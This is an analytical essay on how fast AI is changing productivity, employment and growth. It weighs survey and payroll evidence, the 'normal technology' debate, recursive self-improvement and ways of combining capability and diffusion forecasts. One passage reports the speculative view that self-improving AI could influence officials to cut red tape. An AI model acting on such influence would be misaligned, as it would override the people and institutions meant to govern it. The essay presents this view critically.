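Most executives say AI has not yet changed their firm's productivity. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year.

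These executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected the most, 2.3%, which is still less than the roughly 3% of extra growth needed to meet the threshold for broad economic effects. Executives can't easily tell how much their firm would have sold without AI, so they may well answer "no effect" when the effect is small. The survey is therefore better evidence against large gains than against modest ones.

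Industry data are a little more encouraging. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that industries with more AI use have recently had faster productivity growth, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries that adopt AI early may also be quick to adopt other technologies.

### Jobs and pay

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish survey of 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This was also true of daily users and of people who reported large time savings.

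Chatbots had still changed how people worked. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and about 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Humlum and Vestergaard see this as consistent with the productivity J-curve, since firms were investing in training and reorganisation before any effect on pay or hours. But workers can produce more without a change in their pay or hours, and the study had no financial data on firms after 2022 to check whether output had risen.

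The clearest sign that AI has affected employment is among young Americans. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. After November 2022, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so almost half of the gap comes from that growth.

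Several details suggest that AI is part of the cause. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and no similar gap appears among experienced workers. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and the estimates are larger than those from national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these patterns don't establish a cause, and they find no widespread job losses across the economy.

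The Danish study tests this more directly. Young workers in exposed occupations also fared worse in Denmark, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is strong evidence that chatbots weren't replacing beginners at the firms that adopted them, at least up to 2024. Firms could still have hired fewer beginners because they expected better AI soon, and the more capable coding agents came later.

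Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Workers in those occupations may be getting paid more, or the rise may partly reflect weaker hiring of young people, since average pay can rise when fewer beginners join an occupation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. That still seems right for young workers, though the American gap is now large enough that attributing it to something other than AI would also require an explanation.

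### National productivity

American labour productivity outside farming grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The headline's 3.6% is growth in a single quarter, expressed as a yearly rate. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but about three years of the later period came before ChatGPT's release.

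Recent US productivity growth is surprisingly close to the threshold for broad economic effects. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. With the latest figure of 2.1%, which partly overlaps with 2025, average growth is about 2.5%, one percentage point above the 1.5% trend. Only 2024 meets a stricter reading of the threshold, which requires at least 2.5% growth in every year.

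This acceleration would be hard to attribute to AI on either reading. Growth was fastest in 2024, when only about 5 to 7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production, and it has slowed as use has spread. If AI were the main cause, one would expect growth to rise as use spread, unless the cost of reorganising firms was temporarily hiding a growing benefit.

The national figures are also too noisy to reveal a small effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at a yearly rate of 4.9%. The bureau's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was revised from 1.4% to 2.1% three months after it was first reported. That revision changes growth over the year by almost 0.2 percentage points, about twice the yearly gain that executives attribute to AI.

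### Why slow and fast forecasts both fit

Four years of data are enough to rule out the claims that people need decades to start using AI at work and that AI had caused widespread American job losses by mid-2026. The data are much less informative about how quickly the economic effects will grow, because those effects are still small and the tools keep changing.

Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, roughly what executives report. If that contribution grows by 20% a year, it reaches one percentage point in 2038. If it doubles every year, it passes one point in 2029. In 2026 the contribution would be 0.12 points at the slower rate and 0.20 at the faster one, a difference far too small to find in national statistics. By 2028 the figures would be 0.17 and 0.80, and several quarters of data might be enough to tell them apart.

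A forecaster who expects slow change can point to the flat rate of daily use in 2025 and to the human steps that reduce a 180% rise in commits to a 30% rise in releases. One who expects fast change can reply that much of the evidence concerns older tools. For example, the Danish pay records stop in December 2024, and autocomplete alone raised commits by only about 40%. The two disagree partly about whether better AI will take over the steps that now limit output or only send more work to the people who do them.

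## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves very quickly. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, two weeks after AI 2027. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same slow steps as electricity did, not that its effects will be minor. Their critics think at least some of those steps will be much shorter this time, or that AI can have large effects without them.

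### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) splits adoption further, into individuals learning to use a product and organisations changing around it. The examples below come from the slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

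| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models | Computing costs, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, knowledge that organisations never wrote down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits, time to learn what the tool does well |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Company structure, law, the need for many people to agree |

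A breakthrough in methods directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

At the product stage, the main obstacle is what they call the capability-reliability gap, in which a system can often do a task but not dependably enough to work unsupervised. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero became better than any human in only three hours, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay. Its mistakes were harmless, so it could make millions of them. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But developers had to be cautious in each round because a mistake could kill someone, and the process took over two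 decades.

Adoption is also slower where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly copying doctors' diagnoses.

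Jason Crawford, who wrote the essay on slow transitions for Roots of Progress, also expects the transition to AI to take decades, but he argues that transitions have been getting faster. The transition to agriculture took millennia and the transition to industry took centuries, so decades would be the next step in the pattern. Economic growth has also sped up, from a few hundredths of a percent a year in the stone age to a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and a few percent in the industrial age. He thinks growth above 10% is possible with AI.

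Two earlier transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the series doesn't show when the present transition began. A thirty-year transition that began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, would be 60% complete in 2030, while one that began with ChatGPT's release in 2022 would be only about a quarter complete. Crawford's estimate is therefore compatible with a lot of change by 2030.

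The economist Robin Hanson also expects AI to take decades to have its big impact. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he points to four cycles since 1900 in which enthusiasm for automation rose and fell with the stock market. This is evidence that investors overestimate how soon new technologies will have an impact, but it doesn't show how large their error is this time.

### Reaching users over existing networks

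The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that they studied the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT during a break. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

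Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but many won't use it, or will use it only for minor tasks. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The other study's figure is more than six times as high, but its "clinical decisions" may cover much more than diagnosis, and the two studies may have surveyed very different doctors. We therefore can't tell from either figure how much doctors rely on AI.

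Another of their examples partly supports the view that AI will spread faster. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use of these models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users had been slow to change their habits, but OpenAI got around this with a single update, whereas International Harvester couldn't turn the tractors it had already sold into Farmalls.

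Existing networks therefore speed up early adoption, and today's AI already benefits from them. They speed up adaptation much less, because a software update can't change who is responsible for a diagnosis or how a hospital gets paid. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with personal computers and prefers social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. That comparison works for numbers of users but is weaker for effects on productivity. The paper concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It mainly objects to calling AI normal at all, because AI imitates human thought, while earlier technologies assisted it.

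### AI that does its own integration

In earlier transitions, people had to redesign the factories, billing systems and farm machines. If AI can do this skilled work, firms will no longer have to wait for scarce engineers and consultants. A sufficiently capable AI might also need less redesign. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt to the job, so employers wouldn't have to change the job as they did for earlier technologies. A company doesn't rebuild its offices when it hires an accountant, and it might not have to for an AI that could do everything an accountant does.

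AI may be able to help its users work out where to use it, which an electric motor could not do. If it can, this is the most important difference between AI and electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down. An AI system would have to learn it on the job, separately in each organisation, and privacy rules may stop it from using what it learns in one organisation at another. But a new accountant also has to learn unwritten habits, and usually does so within months. The objection is therefore strong only for systems that learn from experience much less well than people do.

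The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about driving. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed can't be a basic limit on how fast anything can learn to drive. That seems right, although teenagers start with years of experience of moving around in the world. But better learning doesn't solve the separate problem of proving that a driver is safe. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Regulators could accept evidence from simulations or from less serious crashes, but they would have to trust it.

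If AI could integrate itself, technical work would speed up most, so a larger share of each project's time would go to negotiation, trials, or waiting for contracts to expire. AI would also shorten some of these steps, because it could draft contracts and prepare evidence for regulators, but other people would still have to agree.

Today's systems do a modest part of this work, mostly in software. In 2025, OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their businesses. To take over a whole job, including learning how the firm works, an AI system would have to be much more reliable than the systems of 2025.

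### Competition from firms built around AI

AI can spread even if slow companies don't adapt, because faster ones can take their customers. *Lab vs. Life* mentions that faster adoption could come from new companies, lightly regulated countries, and firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. A new firm would have no old procedures to replace, just as a factory owner building a new plant in the 1920s could design it around unit drive from the start.

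Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the most aggressive firms will win. They say that among four companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed partly because of poor safety. This is reasonable evidence about products that can kill people, but it is less relevant to accounting or advertising, where customers may tolerate more mistakes for a lower price. Aggressive firms can also succeed, as Uber's taxi business did despite breaking rules.

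Even successful new firms need time to grow. A firm that starts with 0.1% of a market and doubles its share every year has 1.6% after four years and just over half after nine. If new firms replaced old ones at this very fast rate, they would transform a market well within twenty years but hardly affect it within four. Many small firms growing at once could speed up the change.

Some slow organisations also have few competitors. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, points out that much of the American economy is run or subsidised by government, and that less productive sectors tend to become a larger share of an economy over time, through a mechanism called Baumol's cost disease.

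Suppose 50 workers make goods and 50 provide care, each produces one unit, and people always want equal amounts of both. AI then makes goods workers ten times as productive but leaves care workers' productivity unchanged. About 9 people now make all the goods, and the other 91 provide care. Output of each rises from 50 units to 91, a gain of 82%. Total output can't quite double, however productive the goods workers become, because care limits it.

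Cowen's argument is therefore a better explanation of why growth would not explode than of why AI would have no visible effect. In the same example, making goods workers 6% more productive raises total output by 3%, which meets the threshold for broad economic effects if it happens within three years. Slow sectors could delay that result only if they made up most of the economy or if the fast sectors gained very little.

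### Automating AI research

AI companies could also become much better at AI research without waiting for others to adopt their products. The AI Futures Project considers this the main disagreement. These companies face little regulation, and their staff are skilled at using AI and already work with the companies' newest models. In 2025 the group expected that within two to ten years AI would begin repeatedly improving itself, leading to systems far more capable than people. It thinks those systems could then remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

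*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' reports on this loop. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. In a comparison of research decisions, that model did better than human researchers in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

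The companies produced all these figures themselves, and most don't measure research progress. Lines of code are a particularly poor guide, because little of the increase in code on GitHub led to released software. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing its coding systems consume. It suggests that the company finds them valuable, but a tiny share that grew 100-fold could still be small.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibration, this happens if

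return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 6.5 points. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

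The actual gain has been about 9% per point. The researchers calculated this by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

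This conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grew only threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high, as the researchers say. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point. Research effort has probably also grown faster since the companies began using coding agents, which would raise the threshold.

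The 9% is also an average, so the recent gain could be larger. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first 12 points, then to four times the original level over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be about 28% per point, well above the threshold. The gain from the newest models is what matters for the next few years, and nobody outside the companies can measure it.

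If the loop did become self-sustaining, it might not last. Suppose two steps in training each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. Training then needs about half as much computing power, and improving that step further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. AI researchers might also have to wait for computing power to test their ideas, since about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models.

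Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up first in mathematics, programming and the tuning of algorithms, because AI can check its own work quickly there, and later in messier work. A laboratory could then have AI systems that were very good at research but not much better than earlier systems at running a hospital.

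Automated research therefore mainly brings forward the capability date, and the effect date with it. The diffusion lag itself shrinks only if the new system is good at integration, running firms, or changing the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. But it could remove some of them with the abilities a better design gives it. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

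The claim that AI will cut red tape is much more speculative than the claim that it will speed up research. It depends on AI having far more political influence than any existing system, and governments and voters could respond by tightening the rules. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an article in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

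### Effects that need no diffusion

A technology with few users can still change a great deal if those users are powerful or dangerous. The AI Futures Project considers governments and armed forces the most important adopters apart from AI laboratories. It notes that some reporters suspected American officials of using a chatbot to work out tariffs in 2025, which the government denied. If officials did use one, a single conversation affected world trade while adding almost nothing to statistics on hours of AI use.

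AI can cause harm with even fewer users. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. One group that used AI to make such a weapon could cause a disaster before most companies had adopted AI. A system could also do damage during testing, before it had any customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so society can control them at that stage. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, and regulators responded with automatic trading halts. That response worked because the damage was limited and people could learn from it, which might not be true of a biological attack. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it offers little reassurance about one of the three groups that critics worry about most.

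These effects can happen even if none of the slow steps speeds up. Some need only today's systems, while building a weapon that existing experts couldn't build would probably need much better ones. These effects are also mostly separate from AI's broad economic effects, so someone could expect AI to take twenty years to raise productivity and still think it might cause a catastrophe within four.

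### What would count against each side

Critics complain that almost any outcome would fit the "normal technology" thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could transform society and still be normal. They also claim that AI won't be more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves the people using it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045.

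The complaint is fair about the general outlook but not about the forecast that change will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critic thinks events have already disproved these predictions or soon will. The predictions are harder to judge than they seem, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would count as meaningful, and giving to charity may not be against a person's interests.

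Their essay also gives advice, which makes its predictions harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend keeping people in control of AI and predict that businesses will want to do so. If companies removed human supervision and changed very quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the companies had ignored good advice, but they should still count that as a failed prediction.

The clearest evidence against the economic argument for slow adoption would be large, long-established organisations handing whole jobs to AI within two or three years of a suitable system's release. This evidence would be especially strong in health care or finance, where mistakes have serious consequences. It would also count against the argument if each new generation of AI took much less time to install than the last, even before productivity rose.

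The fast view can be hard to disprove too, because whenever AI fails to transform an industry, supporters of the view can say that the system wasn't capable enough yet. But the AI Futures Project has made claims with dates attached. Its range of two to ten years means that the self-improvement loop should begin by about 2035. It also said in 2025 that the shares of doctors, lawyers and programmers using AI would never be lower than they were then, so a lasting fall below that level in any of the three professions would prove the claim wrong.

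Flat productivity alone wouldn't refute the view that AI will spread fast, because AI might still be unable to do enough of the work. Stronger evidence against that view would be a system that reliably did nearly all of a job in independent trials and cost less than a worker, but that most employers still hadn't adopted five years later. Evidence against the idea that AI will speed up AI research would be laboratories automating more and more of their work while their models improved no faster than before.

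## Turning the record into forecasts for 2030 and 2046

Nobody yet knows how fast AI will spread, but we can now check many forecasts about earlier technologies against what happened. Those checks give some idea of the mistakes to expect when forecasting four or twenty years ahead.

### How adoption forecasts have fared

People often sum up these mistakes with Amara's law, named after the American futurist Roy Amara. It holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. A forecaster who accepted this law would lower four-year estimates and raise twenty-year ones.

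Forecasting in a straight line would produce this pattern. Suppose a technology has a 1% share and someone expects it to gain two percentage points a year, reaching 9% after four years and 41% after twenty. On a logistic curve with a takeover time of twenty years, the true shares are 2.4% and 45%, so the forecast is nearly four times too high at first and slightly too low later. But if the technology starts at 50%, the same yearly gain gives a forecast that is too low at both dates. After four years, the forecast is 58% and the true share is 71%. Straight-line forecasts therefore follow Amara's law only when the technology has barely begun to spread.

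Nuclear power in France departed from the law in a different way. France missed the 1985 target in its 1974 plan, and in 2000 it had fewer than 60 of the 170 plants planned for that year. A plan isn't quite a forecast, because a government can change its mind, but anyone who used this one as a forecast would have overestimated nuclear construction in the short run and overestimated it even more in the long run.

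With solar power, the errors came in the reverse order. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000, and the country fell far short. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have less than 250 gigawatts of solar panels in 2030, but it had more than that by the end of 2016. Solar power was still in its formative phase in 1979 and was growing very fast by 2009, which probably explains the errors better than the length of the forecasts does.

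Driverless cars fit the first half of Amara's law well. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions that company executives made in about 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true, even late. He uses a strict definition, under which a car is not driverless if it sometimes asks a remote human for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions because so many of them were asking staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But by then Waymo was selling rides without a driver in five American cities, so under a looser definition some of the predictions would count as having come true late.

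Brooks has graded his own predictions every year since 2018, and he has found some too pessimistic and others too optimistic. He expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had something that looked like one in San Francisco in 2024, though he doesn't fully count it because of its remote staff. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of American car sales as early as 2027, but their share was 8.9% in late 2024. He didn't foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and more than 500 times in the next eight.

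Brooks's general rule is more pessimistic than his record. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* says that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of use at scale. His software example is Linux, an operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. The 50-year figure is hard to reconcile with American factories, where productivity was already growing quickly in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first electric motors. The mismatch is larger still because Brooks starts counting only once use is widespread.

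Very long-range forecasts can also predict change that is too fast. Fisher and Severini report that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, expected technological progress to become almost vertical by 2025.

A better test of Amara's law would compare many forecasts of different lengths, but advanced AI has almost no resolved forecasts to grade, as Sarma and colleagues note. They also cite a small study which found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Recent forecasts have not followed that pattern. The median on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI researchers' median for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023, and a median that can shift 13 years in one year is not a firm basis for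 a forecast of 2046.

How far a technology has already spread is a more useful guide to correcting a forecast than the forecast's length, and these cases don't justify a standard correction for length. For AI, the extent of the spread depends on the use. Asking a chatbot for help is well past its formative phase, so a cautious four-year forecast could easily be too low. Handing whole jobs to AI has barely begun, so the greater concern there is expecting too much too soon, as executives did with driverless cars.

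### What current forecasts date

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that such forecasts combine a guess about capabilities with a guess about diffusion. Before using a forecast, a reader needs to know what it assumes about each.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a capability, not when it will affect society. His median is 2030 for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as the philosopher Toby Ord reports in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The AI Futures Project also tries to date an earlier milestone, an automated coder that could replace all of an AI company's programmers. That forecast is even further from a date for AI's effects on society, because it could come true without any other company adopting the system.

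Ege Erdil's forecast looks similar but already accounts for a lot of diffusion. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He estimated that people who could do their jobs remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, then asked when the chip maker Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, but 250 years if it kept growing by the same amount, about $80 billion a year.

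Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He reasoned that very fast growth usually slows. He estimates that internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and at most twice since, after inflation. The path is a judgement and his data ended in early 2025, so several more years of doubling would favour the shorter answer.

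By the time customers pay $20 trillion a year for AI chips, most of the diffusion must already have happened. One reader fairly objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what they gain from it. Companies could buy chips well before the chips raise anyone's output, so some lag might remain after Erdil's date, but adding a full historical lag would be a mistake.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running expert panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast leaves open how large AI's effect would be in any one year.

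The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain over a fixed ten years, using what he considers realistic adoption. Karger and colleagues give his figure as about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over the decade. It refers to total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and equipment combined. The formula is

gain = share of tasks affected × average saving per task × labour's share of costs

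*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same approach and gets about 20%. It replaces Acemoglu's average saving of 27% with 175%, a projection from experiments on how much more productive people become with newer models. It multiplies this by a task share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57%.

That total is probably too high even if the experiments are right, because the formula should use the cost saving rather than the productivity gain. If people become 175% more productive at a task, its labour cost falls by 64%, and putting 64% into the formula gives a gain of about 7%.

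Most of the remaining gap comes from adoption. With a saving of 27%, using AI for 19.9% of tasks would still give a gain of 3.1%, more than four times Acemoglu's total of 0.7%, which requires a share below 5%. Acemoglu excludes most tasks that AI might help with because he thinks they are low in value or that AI can't yet do them reliably. The higher estimate counts all tasks that AI can automate, whether or not firms will automate them. A forecaster could reasonably add a lag to the higher estimate but not to Acemoglu's.

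The survey by Karger and colleagues separates AI's capabilities from their effects more clearly than most forecasts do. The researchers asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, to choose between three descriptions of AI in 2030, and told them that these covered capabilities, not adoption. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress, in which AI can do programming jobs that take a person five days. They gave 14% to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

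The same economists expected little change in growth. Their median forecast for American GDP growth was 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that official and private forecasters typically expect for the next several years. Several cited the slow diffusion of earlier technologies as a reason, so their forecast already includes a lag.

If progress is rapid, the median economist expects GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by then. That would shrink the workforce by about half a percent a year relative to the population, so output per worker would grow about half a percentage point a year faster than output per person. Rapid progress could therefore meet the threshold for broad economic effects more easily than the GDP forecast suggests.

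Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Forecasters therefore have reason to spend at least as much effort on the lag as on the capability date.

| Forecast | What it covers | Central estimate | Does it include diffusion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
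| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | No |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 | No |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | Mostly |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI comparable to a "technology of the century" | By 2040 | Yes |
| Acemoglu | Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | Yes |
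| Acemoglu's formula with newer experiments | Productivity gain over ten years | 20%, or 7% with the cost correction | Hardly |
| Economists surveyed in 2025–26 | Yearly GDP growth in 2030 | 2.5% | Yes |

### Ord's case for broad distributions

The central estimates don't show how unsure the forecasters are. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for his milestone, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by then. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gives a 28% chance that it will happen in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that.

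Ord argues that most people should have a distribution at least this wide. Well-informed people have disagreed about these dates for years, and someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong. These experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. He also argues that most of them have wide distributions themselves. In a 2023 comparison, the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra overlapped a lot, even though their medians were far apart.

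Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting the arrival of an AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The second condition is an effect on the world, so his date also includes some diffusion.

Some of the disagreement Ord relies on comes from people forecasting different things. If one expert dates a laboratory system and another dates the automation of all remote work, combining their forecasts will give a wider range than the real uncertainty about either event. Ord warns about these differences, and they don't undermine his conclusion, since experts who use the same definition also disagree by decades. He also gives every informed expert roughly equal weight, but someone may have a good reason to trust one method over another and needn't accept that weighting.

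Ord thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't justify waiting or picking a convenient date. He wants governments to prepare for an early arrival, because that is when they would be least ready. He also wants some people to work on projects that take many years to produce results. For example, he thinks a book takes about five years to have a real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would probably have its influence in time, though it may well not.

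The diffusion lag is also uncertain, because there are only three close historical comparisons and experts disagree even more about AI's effects than about its progress. A forecaster who gives a wide range for the capability date and then adds exactly ten years leaves out much of the uncertainty.

### Combining capability dates with lags

To keep both kinds of uncertainty, a forecaster can list several possible capability dates and several possible lags, give each a probability, and add up the combinations that finish in time:

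P(effect by year T) = sum over all years c of P(capability in year c) × P(lag is at most T − c)

As an invented example, suppose the capability has a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2033 and a 20% chance in 2045. The lag is 2, 10 or 25 years. One forecaster gives these lags probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and another, who expects faster diffusion, gives them 70%, 20% and 10%.

An effect by 2030 requires capability in 2028 and a lag of two years. The first forecaster gets 50% × 30% = 15%, and the second gets 50% × 70% = 35%. For an effect by 2046, capability in 2028 leaves 18 years and capability in 2033 leaves 13, so lags of 2 and 10 years both fit. Capability in 2045 comes too late for any of the three lags.

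| Capability date | Slower lags, by 2030 | Faster lags, by 2030 | Slower lags, by 2046 | Faster lags, by 2046 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| 2033 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 2045 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 15% | 35% | 56% | 72% |

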